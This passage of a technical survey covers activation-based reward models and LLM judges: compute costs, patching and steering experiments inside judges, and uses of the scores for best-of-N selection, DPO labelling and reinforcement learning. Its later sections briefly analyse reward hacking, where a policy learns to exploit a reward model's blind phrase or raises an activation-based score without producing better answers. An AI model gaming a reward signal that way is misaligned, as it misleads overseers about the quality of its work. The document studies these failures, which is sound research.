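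| Layer probe | 256 in the test against LoRA | Two forward passes per label, then a small regression | 164 bytes | Two passes | Read activations |
| Residual-stream probe | A few hundred | Two forward passes per label, then a small regression | About 1 MB | Two passes | Read activations |
| LoRA | 130–256 in these tests | A few forward and backward passes per label | About 17 MB | One pass, or two with order averaging | Weights and memory for training |
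| Full fine-tuning, 24B | 3,349 in the test | Three passes through the data on 16 B200 processors | 94 GB | Two passes with order averaging | Weights and a computing cluster |
| Ordinary trained reward model, 8B | Tens of thousands to millions | Usually one pass through the data | 16 GB at 16 bits | One pass per answer | Weights for training; only scores for use |
| ICRM, 4B | 1–64, after about 65,500 comparisons once | 512 updates on four H100 processors, once | A few pages of text, or more | One pass per answer, including the examples | Weights for training; only scores for use |

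Activation RMs save storage and memory, but probably not computing time. If the estimate of 19,200 passes is right, building one takes more computation than a short LoRA run on the same labels. For 100 criteria, the averaged activations would take 25 MB, LoRA adapters 1.7 GB and separate copies of the fully fine-tuned model 9.4 TB. The storage difference between activation RMs and LoRA is therefore unlikely to determine which one most developers choose.

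The compute needed for inference depends on whether the method scores answers one at a time or compares them in pairs. An ordinary reward model can rank 16 answers in 16 passes, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 240. A knockout tournament reduces this to 30, but a single mistake can eliminate the best answer. ICRM also needs only 16 passes, and because its examples come first in the prompt, the system can process them once and reuse the intermediate results for all 16 answers.

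## What interventions inside judges show

When an Activation RM judges pairs more accurately than the same model without steering, steering may have changed either the model's assessment of the answers or how it turns that assessment into a letter. Accuracy scores don't show which. Experiments that edit a judge's activations during a run come closer to showing this, and most of the relevant ones date from 2026.

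### Decodability, influence and use

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims about a judge's activations. Decodability means a probe can predict the human preference from the activations. Causal influence means editing the activations changes the verdict. Causal use means the judge relied on the decoded signal to reach its verdict.

None of these guarantees the next. A direction in the residual stream might track quality without affecting any later layer, so a probe can read it but editing it does nothing. Another direction might make the judge more likely to answer "A". Adding enough of it will flip verdicts, though it carries no information about which answer is better. Even a direction that passes both tests can be unimportant in practice. If it normally moves the log-odds by 0.1 while everything else moves them by 2, adding 30 times its usual value will flip most verdicts, even though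 the judge's ordinary verdicts hardly depend on it.

Mukherjee and Sitaram claim that information can be decoded from their judges' activations and that editing those activations can change verdicts, but they don't claim that the judges use the decoded information. The two effects also seem unrelated across judges. The depth at which edits start to flip a judge's verdicts has a correlation of only 0.06 with how much that judge gains from a probe.

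### Edits inside 41 judges

Their main technique is patching. They ran each pair in both orders, copied the residual stream at the verdict position from one run into the other, and let the remaining layers run. They did this at ten depths and recorded the shallowest one at which the patch changed the verdict for more than half of the pairs. The median depth was 0.58 of the way through the network. The logit lens, which applies the model's final read-out to earlier layers, first matched the final verdict at 0.91. The patching depth was shallower than the logit lens depth in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements.

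Between those depths, the residual stream apparently already contains the information that determines the verdict, in a form that later layers can use but the final read-out can't. The figure of 0.58 is approximate, because each judge had only 8 to 12 pairs. Taking the shallowest depth that passes also biases the estimate toward early layers, because a patch that truly flips 40% of verdicts has a 17% chance of flipping at least six out of ten. The patch comes from the same pair in the other order, so it shows where the verdict becomes fixed but not whether quality or a surface cue fixed it.

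When judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed much later, at 0.9 to 1.0 of the model's depth. Findings about pairwise judges may therefore not hold for the single-answer scores that best-of-N selection needs.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also looked for the sources of two biases. Switching off the attention heads most responsible for position bias reduced it by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias on others by 51%. For length, they found a direction *û* of length 1 in the residual stream and removed it from each activation vector:

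$$h \leftarrow h - (\hat u\cdot h)\,\hat u.$$

Measured length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for short answers, but agreement with human labels didn't change. Adding multiples of the bias directions flipped about 67% of verdicts.

The position result is the closest of these to an Activation RM, which also disables a chosen set of heads. A search that rewards correct verdicts would plausibly pick the heads behind position bias, since that bias causes errors on every kind of pair. The length result, like SteerRM's result on formatting, shows that reducing a judge's bias does not necessarily make it a better judge.

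The same dose of steering also had more effect in later layers, with a response of 0.13 at 20% of the model's depth, 0.47 at 50% and 1.70 at 90%. By contrast, the function vectors of Todd and colleagues lost their effect in late layers. A vector that works best near the end of the model is more likely to be pushing the output directly towards one verdict.

### What steering heads can reach

A quick way to find important heads is direct logit attribution, which multiplies a head's output by the final read-out. For a pairwise judge, head *m* gets the score

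$$(u_A-u_B)\cdot W_m z_m.$$

A head's direct attribution score counts only what the head adds directly to the final log-odds. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared such scores with the change in the verdict when they removed each component, and found a correlation of only 0.31. Attribution peaked at layer 30, while the causal effect peaked at layer 18. The likely reason is that 82% of the biased effect was indirect, meaning that it passed through later components before reaching the output. The correlation was about the same (0.32) in trained reward models with a scalar head. A check with random heads showed that an earlier estimate of 0.97 for those models was an artefact.

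This favours the Activation RM's head search, which uses REINFORCE to test heads by overwriting them and checking the verdict instead of relying on attribution. The faster method of Ma and colleagues ranks heads by how strongly they respond to solved examples, not by how much they affect the verdict, so a developer who used it for a reward model would need to check the chosen heads by overwriting them.

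The large indirect share also limits how far the constant-shift argument applies, since that argument covers only a linear path to the score.

However, much of the indirect effect passed through the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Their share was 0.63, compared with 0.39 for attention. These shares were calculated separately and needn't add up to 1. An Activation RM overwrites attention heads, which changes what later MLPs receive, but it can't directly edit the output that earlier MLPs have already added to the residual stream.

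### Judge circuits and output formats

Attention heads and MLPs have even more distinct roles in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), a study of why judges contradict themselves when the output format changes. Gemma-3-12B, for instance, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues looked for the internal cause in five models on five tasks, including RewardBench.

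They estimated how much each connection between heads and MLPs contributed to the difference in rating between a good and a bad input. Restoring at most 200 of these connections in a run on the opposite input recovered nearly all of the difference in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task. They then traced the same inputs under two formats, a rating from 1 to 5 and a choice of labels such as "Yes" and "No". They call the shared part the Latent Evaluator and the format-specific parts the Task Formatters.

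In the main ablation test by Feldhus and colleagues, the Latent Evaluators of the five models contained 26 MLPs and four attention heads in total, and three of the models had no heads in theirs. The formatters were typically attention heads in late layers. In Gemma-3-12B, 14 of the 17 heads analysed on a grammar task served only one format. If this pattern holds for other judges, a method that overwrites only heads will have more access to the step that converts the assessment into a verdict than to the assessment.

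To test whether the shared part carries the judgement, they recorded its activations on a prompt that deserved five stars and inserted them into a Yes/No-style prompt that deserved a negative answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the text-only relative of the Qwen model used for the Activation RM, this changed at least 99% of verdicts to the positive label on entailment, sentence similarity and RewardBench. But the rate was below 10% in 11 of the 24 combinations they tested. On entailment, which has three possible labels, it was about 4% or less in the other four models.

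Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the formatters, partly because steering along a single direction at the same components still changed the output. They acknowledge that the supposedly shared activations may themselves be specific to a format. Their account is therefore much better supported for Qwen2.5-7B than for judges in general.

The Latent Evaluator also contributes to more than evaluation. Removing it from Qwen2.5-7B caused a large drop in accuracy on clinical knowledge questions, from 78% to 48%, though removing random components of the same number and type lowered accuracy further, to 20%.

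### A judgement that outlasts the verdict

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, give the clearest evidence that a verdict can change while the assessment behind it stays the same. They asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and varied only the instructions for replying. In some versions "No" meant correct, and others asked whether the answer was incorrect.

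They began with an ordinary linear read-out *w*, the average final-layer activation for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones. Under the usual question, judging an answer correct and preparing to write "Yes" nearly always go together, so labels alone can't separate them and *w* picks up both. To find the part that concerns the reply, Jang and colleagues ran the same input under two instructions and subtracted the activations. The input is the same in both runs, so the difference reflects the instruction. Repeating this for many inputs gave a small set of recurring directions, typically eight, which they call the expression subspace. With those directions as the columns of a matrix *E*, the isolated judgement is

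$$w_{\text{isolated}} = (I-EE^{\top})\,w,$$

which is *w* with its component in the subspace removed.

Finding *E* requires no labels on the inputs, but finding *w* does. The table gives AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The last four instructions were not used to find the subspace.

| Source of the score | Usual question, "Yes" for correct | "No" for correct | "False" for correct | "0" for correct | "Is the answer incorrect?" |
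|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's verdict | 0.788 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.769 | 0.665 |
| Ordinary read-out | 0.815 | 0.640 | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.650 |
| Isolated judgement | 0.818 | 0.781 | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.802 |
| Read-out fitted to each instruction | 0.815 | 0.805 | 0.803 | 0.810 | 0.805 |

On average, the four altered instructions lowered AUROC by 0.127 for the verdict and 0.129 for the ordinary read-out, but by only 0.024 for the isolated judgement. Results were similar for judging entailment and safety.

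These scores measure agreement with benchmark labels, which isn't quite the same as the model's own judgement, so Jang and colleagues also fitted the read-out to the model's answers to the ordinary question. They then applied the isolated version to runs with the negated question. Where the model's verdicts on the two questions contradicted each other, it still predicted the original verdict with an AUROC of 0.953. With Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, a general knowledge test, the two verdicts expressed the same judgement only 29% of the time.

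The disruption appears late in the network. Halfway through, the ordinary read-out had an AUROC of about 0.78 whether the question was normal, negated or used "No" to mean correct. At 90% of the network's depth, its AUROC was 0.813 for the normal question but 0.632 for the negated one. This fits the patching results, in which the information that decides the verdict is present well before the model converts it into a word.

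A steering test shows how the two components mix in one vector. Jang and colleagues added the difference between the correct and incorrect averages at three quarters of depth. Per unit of steering, the log-odds of the reply meaning "correct" rose by 1.30 when that reply was "A" and by 0.46 when it was "B". Suppose the vector adds *j* towards the meaning "correct" and *t* towards the letter "A", whatever the letter means. Then

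$$j+t=1.30,\qquad j-t=0.46,$$

so *j* = 0.88 and *t* = 0.42. About a third of the effect in the first format came from a push towards the letter. The same calculation halfway through the network gives *j* = 0.55 and *t* = 0.06, so there nearly all of the effect followed the meaning. At 0.9 of depth, steering towards "correct" made the right letter less likely when that letter was "B". The same kind of vector can thus act mostly on the judgement or mostly on the letter, depending on the layer.

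About half of the squared length of the ordinary read-out lies in the expression subspace, so a direction that a developer computes as a simple difference of averages, whether for steering or probing, is likely to have a large component that concerns the reply. An easy precaution is to run each labelled example with both assignments of the letters and pool the results. This gave an AUROC of 0.794 under the negated question, nearly as good as removing the subspace. These experiments all used yes-or-no judgements of one item, and the separation may be less clean when a model compares two answers.

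### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

The same vector can also have opposite effects on different inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested difference-of-averages vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes. The average effect was in the intended direction, but the vectors had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

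A vector that mainly favours one reply, such as "A", could produce numbers like these. If "A" is the desired answer to half of the questions, the other half will move in the wrong direction. Braun and colleagues instead attribute the failures to the geometry of the activations. For each training example, they subtracted the activation for the undesired answer from the activation for the desired one. Steering worked better where these differences pointed in similar directions and where the activations for desired and undesired answers overlapped little along the steering vector.

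Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a single direction is often too simple to represent the target behaviour. Barzdukas and colleagues interpret some of their self-preference results similarly, because their averaged vectors reversed legitimate verdicts along with biased ones. Broad criteria such as helpfulness seem likely to have this problem, since answers may be helpful for very different reasons. Developers can check for this problem before steering by measuring how well the activation differences within their labelled pairs align.

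Vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely from one sample to the next, while those built from 200 to 500 were nearly identical. Twelve labels fall in the unstable range, yet an Activation RM with 12 was only about one point less accurate on RewardBench than one with 130. If its gain depended on finding a precise direction for good answers, it should have been clearly less accurate with 12. Averages may be more stable than differences because they keep everything the examples have in common, but that shared part is little help in telling which answer is better.

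Braun and colleagues also found that vectors made with different prompts could point in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, and still perform about equally well. So a vector's success is weak evidence that it represents the intended criterion. They studied only adding a constant vector and doubt that their findings extend to more flexible edits. Overwriting a head also removes its response to the current input, so an Activation RM may fail on different inputs than a judge steered by adding a vector.

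### Assessment or expression in the Activation RM

These results suggest that an Activation RM mostly changes how the model turns an existing assessment into a verdict. It can overwrite the heads behind position bias, and the heads in judge circuits mostly serve a particular output format. It cannot directly change the MLPs that seem to hold much of the assessment. The small benefit from extra labels also supports this view.

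Position bias can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for the large gain that *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* reports for LLaVA on questions about social bias. But steering could have produced that gain by reversing which kind of answer the model tended to pick, without making it better at telling the two kinds apart. Qwen's reversal on long and short summaries could have the same explanation.

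The case remains indirect because Mukherjee and Sitaram, Jang and colleagues, and Feldhus and colleagues do not report testing an Activation RM, and their edits differ from replacing heads with mean activations. A direct test would run the steered and unsteered judges on the same pairs in both orders, then fit identical probes to the residual stream after the last overwritten head. If the order-averaged verdicts improved but the probes did equally well on both judges, steering would have changed only how the judgement was expressed. If the probe on the steered judge were more accurate, even after controlling for length and other surface cues, that would be evidence of a better assessment.

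## Using the scores to select answers and train models

Selecting answers by their score magnifies a bias, as the best-of-16 example with a length bias showed. It can also expose a rare error that hardly affects accuracy on fixed pairs, because an answer that the reward model badly overrates is likely to get the highest score.

Suppose the quality of answers follows a normal distribution. One reward model scores quality perfectly except for a blind spot. It gives the top score to the 2% of answers that contain a certain phrase, though these answers are only of average quality. Another has no blind spot, but its scores contain a lot of random noise. The table gives the quality of the selected answer in standard deviations above average.

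| Answers per prompt | Blind spot (98% of pairs right) | Random noise (80% of pairs right) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 1.28 | 1.43 |
| 64 | 0.64 | 1.90 |

With 64 answers, the chance that at least one contains the phrase is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or 73%, so the more accurate reward model usually selects an average answer. A language model trained on that reward model's scores could learn to use the phrase every time.

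In the 2025 preprint of *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, Chai and colleagues propose using the Activation RM for best-of-N sampling and as a reward in reinforcement learning, but they report results for neither. The abstract of the July 2026 version includes no such results. PreferenceHack doesn't show how well the Activation RM would work for these purposes, because it also uses fixed pairs and covers only already known biases. The most closely related evidence comes from other scores that developers compute from a frozen model's activations.

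### Choosing among a model's own solutions

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, introduced SWIFT, a linear score for solutions to reasoning problems. As the language model writes a solution, SWIFT reads the hidden states of all layers at each token *t* and computes two linear functions of them. One is a reward $r_t$. The other, after a sigmoid, is a weight $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The score of the whole solution is

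$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\sum_t g_t},$$

so tokens that say little about correctness can have little influence. For Llama-3.1-8B this takes about 270,000 weights. The language model has already computed the hidden states, so scoring adds very little work.

SWIFT isn't a few-shot method in its main experiments. Guo and colleagues trained it on 6,000 questions per dataset with eight solutions each, or 48,000 labelled solutions. The labels record whether the final answer matched the reference answer, so they needed no human preferences. The baselines were six open reward models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, plus a version of one of them, Eurus-7B, that they fine-tuned on solutions from the same experiments. These are some of the accuracies on 500 test questions from two mathematics datasets:

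| Reward model | MATH, best of 4 | MATH, best of 16 | MATH, best of 64 | GSM8K, best of 4 | GSM8K, best of 16 | GSM8K, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 55.4 | 59.4 | 62.6 | 80.0 | 86.4 | 87.6 |
| Eurus-7B, fine-tuned | 51.8 | 53.0 | 50.2 | 79.2 | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 52.2 | 52.4 | 53.4 | 77.2 | 81.8 | 85.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 48.8 | 50.8 | 49.0 | 54.8 | 49.8 | 43.4 |

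Llama-3.1-8B wrote the MATH solutions and Llama-3.2-3B the GSM8K ones. A single solution without selection was right 47.2% and 53.0% of the time.

Math-Shepherd's results on GSM8K show that selection can favor wrong answers that a reward model scores too highly. Using it to choose from four solutions was slightly more accurate than generating a single solution, but choosing from 64 was almost ten points less accurate. SWIFT's accuracy kept rising in both tests.

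The fine-tuned Eurus is the fairest baseline because it was also trained on this kind of solution. Averaged over three generating models and the three values of N, SWIFT led it by 57.5% to 51.1% on MATH, but only by 89.0% to 88.4% on GSM8K. Each individual accuracy has a standard error of about two points on MATH and one and a half on GSM8K, so only the MATH lead is convincing. SWIFT may have led on MATH because Eurus scores the finished text, while SWIFT uses the internal states of the model that wrote it, which may reflect the model's confidence at each step.

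Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, is another baseline for problems like these and needs no labels. *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2026) compares it with Clue, a method with no fitted weights. Clue subtracts the hidden state at the start of the model's reasoning from the one at the end. It then checks whether the difference is closer to the average for correct solutions or for incorrect ones, much as sparse attention vectors do with head outputs. On AIME 24, a mathematics competition, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 56.7% with a majority vote over 64 solutions. Voting only among the 16 that Clue ranked highest apparently raised this to 70.0%, a gain of four problems out of 30.

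All of this concerns correctness, which a program can check. Kirin's weak results on everyday conversations suggest that a score for general helpfulness would be much worse for selecting answers.

### Why a better benchmark score may not select better answers

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on a middle layer of frozen Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text. They made faulty copies of web captions, for instance by changing "red fence" to "blue fence", and trained the probe to score the originals higher. They used human preference labels only to choose the layer. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the probe beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for judging answers about images.

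They then used such probes to pick one of 16 candidate answers written by a smaller Qwen3-VL model. A probe's rank on the benchmark didn't predict its rank on this task. In some tests a probe beat majority voting by 7 to 11 points, but so did an untrained judge that used the frozen model's log-likelihoods.

The training objective helps to explain why. If the score could take any form, most of the objective would be lowest at

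$$s(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} + C,$$

where *p*(*y*) is the probability of the answer *y* among the originals, *q*(*y*) its probability among the faulty copies, and β and *C* are constants. This score measures how little an answer looks like one of the faulty copies, which is different from how wrong it is. A caption with three invented objects can outscore one with a single wrong colour if the training edits changed colours and never invented objects. Candidates from one language model tend to share that model's typical mistakes, and neither the training pairs nor the benchmark need contain them.

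Two experiments by Li and colleagues support this account. In one, they split the faulty captions into two groups and trained a probe on each. The probes did about equally well on the benchmark, but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations. In the other, they trained a probe to prefer human captions to the language model's captions for the same images. It picked the caption with more hallucinations in every best-of-N test, presumably because it had learnt to recognise human length and style.

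They tried to fix this by training the probe on the language model's own mistakes. They had the model write candidates, labelled these with inexpensive automatic checks and retrained the probe. Selecting captions with the new probe lowered hallucination by 5.1 points on CHAIR, a measure of how often captions mention objects that aren't in the picture. This drop is relative to the generating models' output before selection, so it includes any gain the old probe would also have made. For image generation, the share of images that passed the checks rose by 5.4 points. But the new probe scored lower than the old one on every reward benchmark.

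Malik and colleagues, however, report that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate strongly with best-of-N performance, although a high score did not guarantee good results in reinforcement learning. The two best-of-N findings are compatible. Reward models from many developers differ widely in general ability, which a benchmark can detect, whereas probes on the same frozen model share its ability and differ mainly in the comparisons used to train them. A developer choosing between two sets of labels for an Activation RM is comparing probes on the same model, and would learn more from a small best-of-N test on that model's own answers than from RewardBench.

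### Abstaining from doubtful verdicts

A system can also use the score to decide when to ask a person. Mukherjee and Sitaram measure a probe's confidence by how far its predicted probability is from one half. They rank the pairs by confidence, compute accuracy on the most confident 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and average the results. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, this average would equal the accuracy on all pairs.

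They compare the probe with the judge's own confidence, which is the margin by which it favors one verdict over the other. The "gain from ranking" columns subtract the earlier plain accuracies of the order-averaged verdict and the layer probe, assuming that the averages come from those two.

| Benchmark | Verdict, average | Gain from ranking | Probe, average | Gain from ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
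| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.431 | −0.025 | 0.822 | 0.064 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.744 | 0.060 | 0.921 | 0.081 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.876 | 0.061 | 0.939 | 0.071 |
| MT-Bench | 0.780 | 0.083 | 0.823 | 0.084 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.677 | 0.069 | 0.697 | 0.075 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.667 | 0.051 | 0.671 | 0.048 |
| JudgeBench | 0.567 | 0.022 | 0.555 | 0.015 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.622 | 0.040 | 0.592 | 0.029 |

On LLMBar, the judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong, so using their margin to decide when to abstain was worse than abstaining at random. The probe's lead there is 0.391, but 0.302 of that comes from its higher accuracy. On the other seven benchmarks, the judge's margin ranked its verdicts almost as well as the probe's confidence ranked the probe's predictions, and sometimes better. Someone judging ordinary answers can therefore use the judge's margin to decide when to abstain, without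 fitting a probe.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested a rule that accepts predictions automatically only while their accuracy stays at 90% or above. It accepted every pair in RewardBench 2, 88% of the pairs in the easy part of RewardBench, and none in the hard, subjective sets. The RewardBench 2 result calls for caution because a probe that relies on length will be confident whenever the lengths differ a lot, even in new pairs where the longer answer is better.

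### Preference labels for DPO

Developers can also use a score to label training data. DPO, the fine-tuning method from the self-preference tests, trains a language model directly on pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}\right]\right),$$

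where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, π the model in training and $\pi_0$ the model it started from. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the change in an answer's log-probability as its score. Any label that names the wrong answer pushes the model in the wrong direction.

Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled the same pairs three times, using a judge's verdicts, a probe on that judge, and human labels. They trained a small model with DPO on each set of labels, then measured how often the resulting model agreed with human labels on other pairs.

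| Benchmark and judge | Size of trained model | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.825 |
| LLMBar, Qwen 7B | 3B | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 0.906 | 0.931 | 0.960 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 9B | 1.5B | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen 7B | 3B | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.963 |

The first row has only 80 test pairs, so its three accuracies correspond to 37 correct answers with verdict labels, 63 with probe labels and 66 with human labels. Probe labels made up 26 of the 29 correct answers by which verdict labels trailed human labels. For the larger model, they made up 12 of 19. The verdict labels on LLMBar were right only 53% of the time, so DPO could learn almost nothing from them.

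On RewardBench 2 the gains are one to three points, and the last row's gain disappeared in the rerun mentioned earlier. The verdicts there were evidently good enough for DPO. It can learn a consistent pattern from labels with many scattered mistakes, so a trained model can be more accurate than the labels it learnt from.

Length could also explain much of this table. Always choosing the shorter answer gets about 80% of the LLMBar pairs right, close to the results for probe labels, and the length-only classifier's 96% on RewardBench 2 matches the results for human labels. The models may have learnt mainly which answer lengths score well on these benchmarks. DPO is usually used to train models to write good answers, and agreement with labels on existing pairs doesn't measure that. People could test it by comparing new answers from the three trained models.

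Li and colleagues came closer to such a test by measuring what the trained model wrote. One round of DPO on pairs from a model's own captions reduced its hallucinations by 3 to 6 CHAIR points, without making it worse at answering questions.

Probe labels are useful only when some pairs have no human label. A developer with only 200 labelled pairs would do better to run DPO directly on the human labels. If the developer also had 20,000 unlabelled pairs, the probe could label them, as long as both sets contain similar answers.

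### When the policy changes during training

DPO usually works from a fixed set of answers, but in reinforcement learning the language model, called the policy, keeps writing new ones. A reward model that is not updated has learnt from answers like those the policy wrote at the start of training. As training raises the scores, the policy's answers become less like these, and the scores become less reliable while having more influence on the policy.

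Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tried to keep the reward model up to date by showing it the policy's hidden states. Their method, R2M, starts from an ordinary trained reward model, so it isn't a few-shot method. The reward model reads an answer and produces its usual final vector *H*. An added attention layer uses *H* to pick out information from the policy's last-layer states for the same answer, which gives a second vector *Ĥ*. The scoring head receives the mixture

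$$H_{\text{final}} = (1-\omega)\,\hat H + \omega H.$$

The weight ω starts at 1 and falls along a cosine curve to a set minimum, so the policy's states have more influence as training goes on.

After each update of the policy, R2M also trains the added attention layer and the scoring head, while the rest of the reward model stays frozen. This needs no new human labels, because R2M uses the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt as the preferred and rejected answers in a Bradley-Terry loss. A second term in the loss spreads out the scores of answers to the same prompt, which otherwise become nearly equal late in training.

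Adding R2M to RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm related to REINFORCE, raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2–8.0%. The gain was 2.9–6.1% after correcting for answer length, so some of the improvement may come from longer answers. The win rate on a summarisation task rose by 6.3%.

R2M's labels have a weakness because they come from the reward model's own scores. If the model overrates long answers, the longest answer to a prompt will tend to become the preferred one, and the update will strengthen the mistake. Using the policy's current states might help a reward model apply its learned preferences to unfamiliar answers, but it can't reveal that those preferences were wrong. The paper's theory has a similar limit. It bounds the reward error by the sum of two terms, one of which grows as the policy drifts, and using the policy's states reduces only the other term.

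In the retraining by Li and colleagues, automatic checks provided outside correction because they could contradict the probe. People could provide the same correction for a few-shot reward model by labeling a few dozen of the policy's recent answers at intervals. The developer could then recompute the averages and repeat the head search, or refit the probe. This is practical because each round needs so few labels, and that is probably the best argument for few-shot methods in reinforcement learning, but the approach has yet to be tested.

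### Training against an activation-based score

When a separate frozen model scores the finished answer, the policy can raise its reward only by writing different text. But if the score comes from the policy's own activations, as it would if someone trained a model on its own SWIFT score, each update also changes the activations being scored. The policy could then raise its score through internal changes that don't improve its answers, and a probe fitted before training might no longer measure the same property, even on the same text.

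There is little direct evidence on how this works in practice. A forum post, *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl*, describes training a policy with a direction in its activations as part of the reward. The direction correlated moderately well with correct answers, yet the policy performed worse than one rewarded only for correct answers. The post attributes this to other things the direction also tracked, such as difficulty, length and style. Features from a sparse autoencoder worked better as a reward. This is one unreviewed experiment, but the same failure can be expected from any score that merely correlates with quality.

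Training with these scores requires the same general precautions as training with any other reward model, including a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Human ratings that are not used in the reward can show whether the answers are still improving. If the score keeps rising while those ratings fall, the developer should stop training or collect new labels.
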